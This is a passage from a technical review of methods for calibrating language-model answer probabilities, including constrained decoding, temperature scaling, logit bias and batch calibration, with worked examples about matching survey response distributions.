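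Park and colleagues' method, adaptive reweighting (ASAp), starts with $h = 1$ for every allowed token, which is ordinary masking, and lowers these estimates as sampling uncovers invalid continuations. In the five-digit example, a single draw of 00000 shows that half the probability was invalid at each of the last four steps, so the estimate for an initial 0 drops to 1/16. A real grammar has far too many beginnings to explore this way. The estimates eventually converge, but Park and colleagues found that this could take thousands of samples. On the database scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than masking was.

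Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of techniques that reach a distribution by repeatedly revising a sample. It takes a masked output $w$, keeps some beginning of it (possibly nothing), and generates a new ending with masking to get a candidate $w'$. With $P$ for the model's unrestricted probability of a whole output and $q$ for the probability of proposing one output from the other, it accepts the candidate with probability

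$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

The total probability of all valid outputs cannot be computed, but it cancels from the fraction. In the five-digit example, all strings have the same $P$. If each proposal is generated from scratch, masking proposes 00000 with probability 1/2 and any other permitted string with probability 1/32. A proposed move away from 00000 is therefore always accepted, while a proposed move back is accepted with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step and 0.07 after five, close to the correct 0.059.

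On benchmark problems, ten steps reduced the KL divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on how much of the old output the method kept. Keeping none of it worked best. The factors are rough because the divergences include an unknown constant. Each step requires another full or partial generation.

SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, learns $h$ in advance. The masking software already tracks the text's position in the grammar. SHIM takes 1,000 unrestricted outputs from the model, labels each as valid or invalid, and trains a small classifier to predict validity from this position and the next token. During generation, it adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to each allowed token's logit. On the five-digit problem, about 500 of the 1,000 outputs would start with 0 and about 31 of those would be valid, so the classifier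 would learn to predict a probability near 1/16 for a first digit of 0.

| Method | Distribution it samples | KL divergence from the correct one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Distorted | 0.165 | 2.97 seconds per output |
| Rejection sampling | Correct | 0 | About 250 attempts per valid database script |
| ASAp | Correct in the limit | 0.351 | 16.62 seconds per output |
| MCMC, ten steps | Correct in the limit | 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than masking | 2.4 to 20 times SHIM's time |
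| SHIM, logistic regression | Approximate | 0.038 | 2.52 seconds per output |
| SHIM, small neural network | Approximate | 0.035 | 3.64 seconds per output |

The figures for masking, ASAp and SHIM are averages over 14 grammars for logical formulas, all with Mistral-7B. MCMC's KL figure comes from experiments with Llama, and its compute figure from a small pilot by SHIM's developers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar, which puts it at a disadvantage because it is correct only in the limit of many samples, but it was already by far the slowest method.

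SHIM seems useful for formats that will be reused many times, since fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar and model. Its advantage is less dependable elsewhere. On four database queries, the logistic regression beat masking on three and lost on the fourth, with a divergence of 0.375 against masking's 0.251. SHIM also needs examples of valid outputs, and if only 0.4% of unconstrained outputs are valid, as with the database scripts, a sample of 1,000 contains about four.

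### A guarantee of form only

Even a perfect version of any of these methods preserves the model's relative probabilities for the permitted answers. Conditioning divides each permitted answer's probability by the same total, so an option that was 18 times as likely as another remains so. In question A, the original model gave no probability to replies outside the permitted set, so constraining it changes nothing, and the total variation distance from the human shares stays at 0.50. Plain masking can change the odds between longer answers, but the change depends on how the options are worded and how the model would have continued them.

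Constrained decoding requires no human answers, so it has no fitted parameters that could fail to carry over to new questions. For the same reason, it has no information about what share of a population chose each answer. The mask encodes only that nobody gave an answer outside the list. Suppose 30% of adults in one country and 80% in another answer yes to the same question, and the prompt names neither country. The constrained model gives the same distribution for both, so its probability of yes must be off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

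## Temperature scaling: one number for every question

Constrained decoding keeps the odds between permitted answers as they were, so an overconfident model stays overconfident. Temperature scaling changes those odds with a single number, the temperature $T$. If a model gives $K$ possible answers the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the corrected probability of answer $k$ is

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

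Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 0.90 and no 0.10, which is odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of both probabilities, so the odds become 3 to 1 and yes falls to 0.75. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, so yes rises to 0.99.

### Fitting the temperature

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-no forecasts varied too much or too little. Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a way to calibrate neural networks.

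To fit a temperature, one needs labelled examples that the model did not see in training. One runs the finished model on each example, stores the logits, and picks the $T$ that minimises the average log loss (also called the negative log-likelihood),

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p^{(T)}_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $x_i$. To match a population, $y_i$ would instead be the answer one respondent gave. Only $T$ varies, so the network does not have to run again, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

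For example, suppose a model always gives one of two options a probability of 0.95 and is right 80% of the time. Its odds are 19 to 1, but they should be 4 to 1. The best temperature is $\ln 19 / \ln 4$, or about 2.1, which lowers its confidence to 0.80.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum, provided the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted temperature makes the model certain of every answer. This could easily happen with two dozen or so easy examples. A simple protection is to forbid temperatures below 1.

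Guo and colleagues tried the method on image and document classifiers. For one image classifier with 100 categories, a temperature fitted on 5,000 images cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. They also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the single number with a full linear transformation of the logits. With 100 categories, this has 10,100 parameters, and it overfitted so badly that the ECE rose to 0.255. A third version gave each category its own multiplier and added constant. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and the ECE was again 0.013. These networks were apparently about equally overconfident in every category, which is when a single temperature works well. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the fitting and test examples come from the same distribution.

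### The other temperature

Most people know temperature as a setting for sampling a model's answers. The formula is the same as in temperature scaling, but users choose the value by taste, raising it for variety and lowering it for predictability. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studies this setting on competition mathematics and reports that the best temperature differed from problem to problem.

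The sampling temperature and the fitted temperature multiply. Sampling at 0.6, the default in those experiments, raises the probability of the model's most likely answer to question A from 0.90 to 0.99. Someone who estimated the answer shares by counting these samples would need a temperature of 8.3 to get the same result as a temperature of 5 applied to the original probabilities. A fitted temperature is therefore valid only for the sampling setting that produced the probabilities it was fitted to.

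### Whole answers and single tokens

When the answer is an option letter, the formula applies to one token. For longer answers, one can apply it to the probability of each whole answer or to each token in turn, and the results differ. Sampling software scales each token, because scaling whole answers exactly requires a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens.

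Suppose a survey question has three options: "Agree", "Disagree somewhat" and "Disagree strongly". For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

| Option | Model | Whole answers, $T=2$ | Each token, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Disagree somewhat | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Scaling each token turns the least likely answer into the most likely one. The first word has a probability of 0.30 for "Agree" and 0.70 for "Disagree", which begins both of the other options. Flattening these probabilities moves probability to "Agree". As $T$ grows, "Agree" approaches 1/2 and the other two options approach 1/4 each, so even the limit depends on how the options are worded.

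Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which raising the temperature of each token makes the output *less* varied. A model writes two binary digits. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.51, and the second is almost an even choice after a 1 but nearly always 0 after a 0. Raising $T$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy, a standard measure of spread, from 1.55 to 1.52 bits, because the first digit is 0 more often, and the second is then almost certain to be 0 too. The effect is small, and it is still an open question whether it matters in real language models.

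A more practical problem is that high temperatures ruin unrestricted text. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models for random numbers from specified distributions. At a temperature of 3, no model gave valid output more than 30% of the time, and at 5 almost no output was valid. No temperature matched their fine-tuning results. Output becomes invalid because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose four option letters have a total probability of 0.999 and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. At a temperature of 5, the four letters together keep only about 0.1% of the probability.

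On a closed survey question, one can avoid both problems by first computing the probability of each complete option and then applying the temperature only to those probabilities.

### What no temperature can change

Under the formula, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{(T)}}{p_j^{(T)}} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

If answer $i$ was more likely than answer $j$, the ratio in brackets is above 1, and so is any positive power of it. Temperature scaling therefore keeps the answers in the same order, so the model's top answer and accuracy don't change.

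As $T$ grows, $1/T$ approaches zero and every ratio approaches 1. The probabilities still sum to 1, so each approaches $1/K$, and raising the temperature can lead only to the uniform distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, the top answer's probability approaches 1.

Between these extremes, the temperature sets only how spread out the answers are. Mattei and Loureiro show that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, the scaled one is closest to the model's original in KL divergence. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top answer.

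When a simulated population is an average over groups, raising the temperature can flatten each group's distribution but make the average more lopsided. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for one half of the population and 0.01 for the other half, an average of 0.405. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.67 and 0.09, and the average falls to 0.38, which is further from an even split.

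### Question A at different temperatures

On question A, the model assigned a probability of 0.90 to "not much", an answer that 40% of people gave. Numbering the options from 1 to 4 lets us calculate a mean for each distribution.

| | 1. A great deal | 2. A fair amount | 3. Not much | 4. Not at all | Total variation distance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | | 2.60 |
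| $T=1$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.99 |
| $T=2$ | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 2.88 |
| $T=5$ | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 2.69 |
| $T=10$ | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 2.60 |
| $T\to\infty$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

The best temperature is about 5, which cuts the distance from 0.50 to 0.14. Minimising log loss on the human answers would give a temperature of about 4.5, with nearly the same distance, and would cut the KL divergence from 0.83 to 0.06. The improvement depends on getting the temperature roughly right, since a temperature of 2 does no better than a blind guess. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that temperature-scaled answer probabilities are also highly sensitive to the temperature on opinion and preference data.

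Most of the remaining error comes from the order of the answers. The model ranks option 4 above option 2, while people gave option 2 more than twice as often as option 4. Let $q_2$ and $q_4$ be the corrected probabilities. Since $q_4$ is always at least $q_2$, the errors on these two options add up to at least

$$(0.35 - q_2) + (q_4 - 0.15) \;\ge\; 0.20$$

Any correction that preserves the order therefore leaves a total variation distance of at least half that, or 0.10. The other 0.04 arises because all four probabilities depend on a single temperature, and the temperature that is right for option 3 puts too much probability on option 1.

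A temperature that suits one question can also make the match worse on another. Suppose the model gives the same four probabilities on question B as on question A, but people largely agree on B, with shares of 0.02, 0.06, 0.86 and 0.06. The model starts only 0.04 away from these shares, and a temperature of 5 increases the distance to 0.46. Fitting one temperature to both questions gives about 2.1, which leaves distances of 0.24 on question A and 0.23 on question B. The average distance falls only from 0.27 to 0.23. No rule that uses the model's answer probabilities alone could do well on both questions, because those probabilities are identical.

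Another problem is that raising the temperature moves the model's mean toward the middle of the scale, here 2.5, regardless of how people answered. On question A this happens to help, because the people's mean lies between the model's and the middle. At a temperature of 10, the two means are almost equal, even though the distribution fits worse than at 5.

Now suppose people's answers to another question on the same scale split 0.30, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, and the model gives 0.05, 0.90, 0.04 and 0.01. The means are 2.00 and 2.01, so the model has the average right and only the spread wrong. A temperature of 3 cuts the total variation distance from 0.45 to 0.12, but it moves the mean to 2.21. A researcher who reports average scores would have been better off without the correction. (Adding a suitable bias to each option's logit can hold the mean in place.)

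### How well it works for accuracy

Temperature scaling was designed to make confidence match accuracy, and there is good evidence that it does. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested it on content moderation, where models had to decide whether to flag about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

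| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, using about 700 labelled items, without changing any decisions. That is useful for a model that already decides well, but Llama had flagged 85% of the harmless items and still flagged them afterwards. It also still had the highest ECE. Its flags were right only slightly more than half the time, while its rarer decisions not to flag were more reliable. A temperature adjusts confidence in both kinds of decision in the same way, whereas subtracting a constant from the logit for "flag" would adjust them differently.

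Hu also notes that the correction leaves the ranking of items by confidence unchanged, so a moderation team would send the same items to human reviewers as before. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when there are two options. With three, a model might give 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question and 0.55, 0.45 and 0 on another. It is more confident on the first, but at a temperature of 3 its top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.52, which reverses the ranking.

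These are small open models answering yes-no questions, and the even mix of harmful and harmless items is artificial. Harmful content makes up a much smaller share of what appears on most real platforms, so they would probably need different temperatures.

### Temperatures that vary with the input

If a single temperature is too rigid, it can be replaced with one that depends on the input. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a small network that predicts a temperature for each token from the language model's internal state. The language model's weights stay fixed, and each temperature preserves the ranking of the possible tokens at that step. The added network was trained on a general set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Where the model's top token was wrong, training pushed the probabilities at that step towards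 uniform.

On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an ECE of 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. Xie and colleagues argue that one temperature does poorly because few of the tokens in a written response carry facts, so the temperature is fitted mostly to the other tokens.

The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with ordinary log loss and the adaptive one with their own loss. The choice of loss mattered a great deal, since the same added network got 0.149 and 0.226 with two alternative losses. They also fitted the single temperature on general instructions and tested it on exam questions, a change that a fixed temperature should handle poorly.

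Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They fitted each correction on about 60,000 examples from the same dataset they tested it on, and tried both kinds of loss for every method. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they took confidence from groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. A single temperature generally gave better calibration than the adaptive method, and it also separated right answers from wrong ones better. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the spread of Qwen's answers separated right from wrong with a score of 0.78 under a single temperature and 0.58 under adaptive temperatures, where 0.5 is chance. They found that the adaptive method overfits filler words, which are common and don't indicate whether an answer is right.

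The two studies measure confidence differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Adaptive temperatures may still help when the fitting data differ from the questions the model later answers, but they seem to do more harm than good when the two match.

An adaptive temperature could help match a target population by treating questions A and B differently, if the model's internal state reflects how divided people are. It would have to be trained on human answers to many questions, since correct answers don't show how divided people are. Even the best temperature for each question would leave question A at a distance of 0.14.

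Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, grew out of temperature scaling but retrains the model's weights, so it is not post-hoc. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and its own added constant, then solves two nested problems, an approach they call bilevel. The inner problem trains the weights to predict the right answers under the current temperatures and constants. The outer problem, which requires no labels, adjusts the temperatures and constants to make predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, while the inner problem keeps it from flattening every prediction.

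Jin and colleagues tested CALM and ordinary temperature scaling on exam-style multiple-choice questions. They fitted the methods on either similar exam questions or Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions and responses. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | No correction | Temperature, from Alpaca | CALM, from Alpaca | Temperature, from exams | CALM, from exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
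| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

For two of the four models, a temperature fitted on Alpaca was worse than no correction. CALM improved all four and beat the transferred temperature on three. But CALM needs access to the weights, training data and data-centre GPUs, and it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Its results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs.

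The plain temperature, when fitted on exam questions, beat CALM on every model, often by a wide margin, and also beat the version of CALM trained on Alpaca. Jin and colleagues set aside about a thousand questions for calibration. Someone who can label that many questions of the right kind therefore has little reason to retrain a model just to calibrate its confidence.

CALM's outer goal is also better suited to accuracy than to matching a population. Spreading the answers out makes sense for a model known to be overconfident about facts, but on question B, where 86% of people agree, it would move the model's answers away from theirs.

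## Logit bias: a separate correction for each answer

A temperature flattens or sharpens all of a model's answers together, so it never changes their order. A logit bias can, because it treats each answer separately. One adds a number $b_k$ to the logit of answer $k$ before applying softmax, which turns the model's probabilities $p_k$ into

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{b_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{b_j}}$$

A bias of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles an answer's odds relative to any answer with a bias of zero. A bias of −∞ rules the answer out, as the mask does in constrained decoding. Adding the same amount to every bias leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a question with four options has three free biases.

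Some commercial interfaces let users add a bias to individual tokens. But for closed survey questions, as with a temperature, it is safer to apply the biases to the probabilities of complete options.

### Matching one question exactly

Let $t_k$ be the share of the target population that gives answer $k$, and set

$$b_k = \ln\frac{t_k}{p_k}$$

Then $p_k e^{b_k} = t_k$. The target shares already sum to one, so $q_k = t_k$ for every answer. The match is exact on any question where the model gives every answer a nonzero probability, however wrong those probabilities are.

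On question A, people's answers split 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15, and the model gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.90 and 0.05. The biases are therefore 2.30, 2.17, −0.81 and 1.10, and adding them to the logits reduces the total variation distance from 0.50 to zero. The best temperature only reduced it to 0.14.

The formula for these biases contains the survey result, so anyone who can compute them already knows how people answered and doesn't need a model. The biases are only useful if they also work on a question where the share of people choosing each answer is unknown.

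### The same biases on another question

Take another invented question, C, with four options. The model is again far too confident, but this time in option 1.

| Question C | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Model with question A's biases | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
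| Model at question A's temperature of 5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The biases that were perfect on question A make the model's probabilities on question C worse. They raise option 1 and lower option 3, because on question A the model assigned too little probability to option 1 and too much to option 3. The temperature carries over well because it lowers the probability of whichever answer is most likely.

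Fitting one set of biases to questions A and C together helps only somewhat. The derivative of the average log loss on the human answers with respect to $b_k$ is the average corrected probability of answer $k$ minus its average human share. At the minimum the two are equal, so shared biases get each answer's *average* share right over the fitting questions, but errors can remain on individual questions as long as they cancel out in the average. The remaining distance is about 0.21 on each question, which is worse than with a single temperature of 5, even though three numbers are fitted.

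In other examples, the biases transfer better than the temperature. On question D, suppose people split 0.30, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, and the model again favours option 3, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.09, 0.82 and 0.03. Question A's biases cut the distance from 0.62 to 0.03, while a temperature of 5 only cuts it to 0.30. These examples show that either correction can transfer or fail, but they can't show how often each happens on real surveys. That depends on whether a model's errors are tied to particular answers or to whichever answer it gives the highest probability.

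Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) formalize this condition in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They learn one bias for each token in the vocabulary and add it at every generation step to increase reward on mathematics and reasoning problems. They prove that one fixed set of biases is optimal if the ideal correction is the same in every context, apart from a constant added to all tokens. For survey answers, the equivalent condition is that $\ln(t_k/p_k)$ differs between any two questions by the same amount for every answer $k$. Between questions A and C, the differences are 3.11, 0.38, −2.42 and −1.20, so the condition does not hold.

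The fixed biases improved accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' benchmarks, so the method can be of some use even if the condition doesn't hold exactly. On a multiple-choice science test, though, they first shuffled the options so that the method couldn't simply learn to prefer a position in the list.

### Estimating a preference from an empty question

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 language models whether conclusions containing words such as "probably" and "might" followed from a premise. Most models leaned towards yes or towards no whatever the logic required, and the direction varied by model. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always said yes would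 score zero. By this measure, only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

The lean also depended on wording. Asking "Is it incorrect that…" rather than "Is it not correct that…" could change accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points, though the two questions mean the same thing. A bias estimated with one wording may therefore be wrong for the other.

The simplest way to estimate such a preference is to give the model a question with nothing in it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, called this contextual calibration. They showed GPT-3 two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", then put "N/A" where the next review should have been. With nothing to judge, the two labels ought to be equally likely, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and rescales, which is the same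 as setting

$$b_k = -\ln p_k(\text{empty input})$$

A real review that GPT-3 scored as 0.65 positive would be corrected to 0.53. A review now has to score above 0.618, instead of 0.50, to be called positive.

Part of the preference came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often or near the end, and reordering four examples could change its accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. Contextual calibration improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it less dependent on the choice of examples. Zhao and colleagues compare the method to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from accuracy calibration.

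"N/A" is not neutral for every task. When the model has to judge whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" produces two identical texts, which a model may take as a match. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on such a task from 81% to 57%.

### Estimating it from real questions

Zhou and colleagues estimate the preference from the questions themselves. Batch calibration averages the log-probability of each answer over $M$ questions and subtracts the average:

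$$b_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln p_k(x_i)$$

Batch calibration needs no labelled examples, and about ten questions were enough for strong results. Averaged over 13 language tasks, it raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered accuracy to 62.4%. For the larger PaLM 2-L, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.1% with batch calibration and to 77.8% with contextual calibration. Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the biases by a strength fitted on labelled examples, which added another percentage point for PaLM 2-S.

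*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) modifies this method by using calibration questions with known answers, chosen so that each answer is correct equally often. If "no" were correct for most of the questions, a good model would look biased towards "no". *RBCorr* computes the average log-probability of each answer once, on this balanced set, and subtracts it from that answer's log-probability on all the remaining questions.

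They tried calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size, and found that about 100 questions gave stable results. Their 12 open models came from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Options | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
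|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 2 | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 3 | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Humanities exams | 4 | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Social science exams | 4 | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

RBCorr helps most when the model starts with a strong preference for some options. Bhatt and Ivanova measure this preference by comparing how often each option is the model's top answer with how often it is correct. On the reading questions, the total variation distance between these two distributions fell from 0.41 to 0.01. On the exams there was little preference to remove and hardly any accuracy to gain. The post-trained version of the same model also gained less, between 0 and 6 points on the yes-no tests. RBCorr's advantage over batch calibration,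 an older method, is small throughout, so someone without labelled questions would lose little by using batch calibration instead.

These measurements count top answers over a whole test, so they don't show whether the model's probabilities on any one question match the share of people who give each answer. A model could answer yes and no equally often and still put all its probability on one answer every time.

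### How far a bias carries over

All the gains in the table were measured on questions outside the calibration set but from the same dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova then took the biases from one dataset, model or prompt format and applied them to another, changing one thing at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias that came from calibrating on the target itself. For this test they used larger calibration sets of 500 questions.

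| What changed | Pairs tried | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The success rates may be a little too low, because when calibrating on the target gains almost nothing, as on the exams, keeping 80% of the gain is largely luck. But the average results were poor too. Biases from another model or prompt format didn't improve accuracy, and they slightly worsened the preference for particular answers. The transfers tested were also fairly easy, since the two models always came from one family and the two datasets always had the same kind of answers.

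These results make it plausible that biases fitted on part of a questionnaire would hold on the rest of it, as long as the model, prompt and answer scale stay the same. They give little reason to reuse the biases on a different survey. Because the tests all have correct answers, unlike most survey questions, even reuse within one questionnaire needs checking against the share of people who chose each answer.

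### Why a balanced answer is the wrong target for a survey

If an exam's correct answers are spread evenly across A, B, C and D, a model that answers C half the time must be making mistakes, and moving its answers towards balance will tend to help. RBCorr builds this balance into its calibration set, and batch calibration aims for equal average log-probabilities across the answers. Contextual calibration makes the weaker assumption that an empty question should produce an even split.

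Nobody can make a population's answers divide evenly. Suppose a survey asks ten yes-no questions about rare experiences, 10% of people say yes to each, and a model gives yes a probability of 0.10 on each question. Batch calibration treats the low average for yes as a bias and raises the probability of yes to 0.50 on every question. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the population's rises from zero to 0.40.

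People's answers divide much more evenly on some survey questions than on others. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people. People's answers about their sex split almost evenly, but most said no when asked whether they had given birth in the past year. The pretrained models spread their answers about equally widely on both questions.

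Much of the models' behaviour came from the letters labelling the options. To measure this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with its options in different orders, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a model's answers depended only on content, it would choose A as often as any other letter, averaged over all the orders. Every model chose A substantially more or less often than that, and models of a few billion parameters or fewer were especially likely to choose it.

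They then translated the letters back into answers and averaged each answer's probability over all the orders. This cancels any advantage an answer gets from its place in the list without assuming that people are evenly divided, so it is reasonable for surveys too. (With an ordered scale, one would reverse the options rather than shuffle them.) After this adjustment, pretrained models gave nearly uniform answers to every question. Post-trained models varied more but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

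Some of that uniformity may come from the averaging. Suppose a model favours yes by odds of 4 to 1, and labelling an answer A multiplies its odds by 100. The probability of yes is then 0.998 when it comes first and 0.038 when it comes second. These average to 0.52, which almost erases the model's clear lean towards yes. Averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling would give the correct 0.80. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the published result, though it should matter most for the small models with the strongest letter preferences. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the census questions ask for personal facts, such as sex and health insurance, that a model has no basis for predicting when the respondent is unspecified.

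The study also found that, on the census and three opinion surveys, models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. A correction that flattens a model's answers will improve its match with those groups even if it adds no information about them, so judging a correction by how well it matches people can be misleading.

The correction can also target a human prior instead of a uniform one. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), replaces a model's prior preference among the answers with a prior from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. If $m_k$ is the model's prior for answer $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one, the substitution amounts to a bias of $\ln(h_k/m_k)$. The human prior has to come from questions other than the one being predicted, or the correction already contains part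 of the answer. Johnson tested the approach in 2022 on Google's PaLM, which is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

With a human target, one also has to decide whether the biases should attach to an answer's letter or to its meaning. A model may prefer the letter A whatever the answer says, or it may prefer agreeable or generous answers, which may sit at opposite ends of the scale in two neighbouring questions. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the second kind of preference in survey answers across four social domains. If a questionnaire asks for agreement with "immigrants strengthen the country" and then with "immigrants are a burden", a bias fitted to "strongly agree" on the first statement would push answers to the second in the wrong direction. One would have to recode the answers before fitting the biases,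 so that each option means roughly the same thing on every question.

### Adding a temperature

A model can be overconfident in general and also prefer particular answers, so it makes sense to fit a temperature and biases together:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{b_k}$$

With four options, this method has four free parameters. Vector scaling, in which Guo and colleagues gave each category its own multiplier $w_k$ and its own bias, has seven. *probly* (2026), which describes a range of methods for measuring uncertainty, notes that vector scaling becomes ordinary temperature scaling when every $w_k$ is $1/T$ and every bias is zero.

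Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, go further with Dirichlet calibration. It takes the logarithms of the model's probabilities, multiplies them by a full matrix $W$, adds a bias for each answer and applies softmax:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

The off-diagonal entries of $W$ let one answer's probability affect the correction to another. On a trust question, for example, the method could learn to move some of the excess probability from "not much" to "a fair amount" when a model assigns a very high probability to "not much". With four options, the method has 15 free numbers.

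Kull and colleagues show why a temperature alone may not be enough. After temperature scaling, an image classifier with ten categories had nearly the right confidence in its top answers, but it still systematically overestimated the probability of one category and underestimated that of another. The usual ECE didn't detect these two errors because it is calculated only from the top answers.

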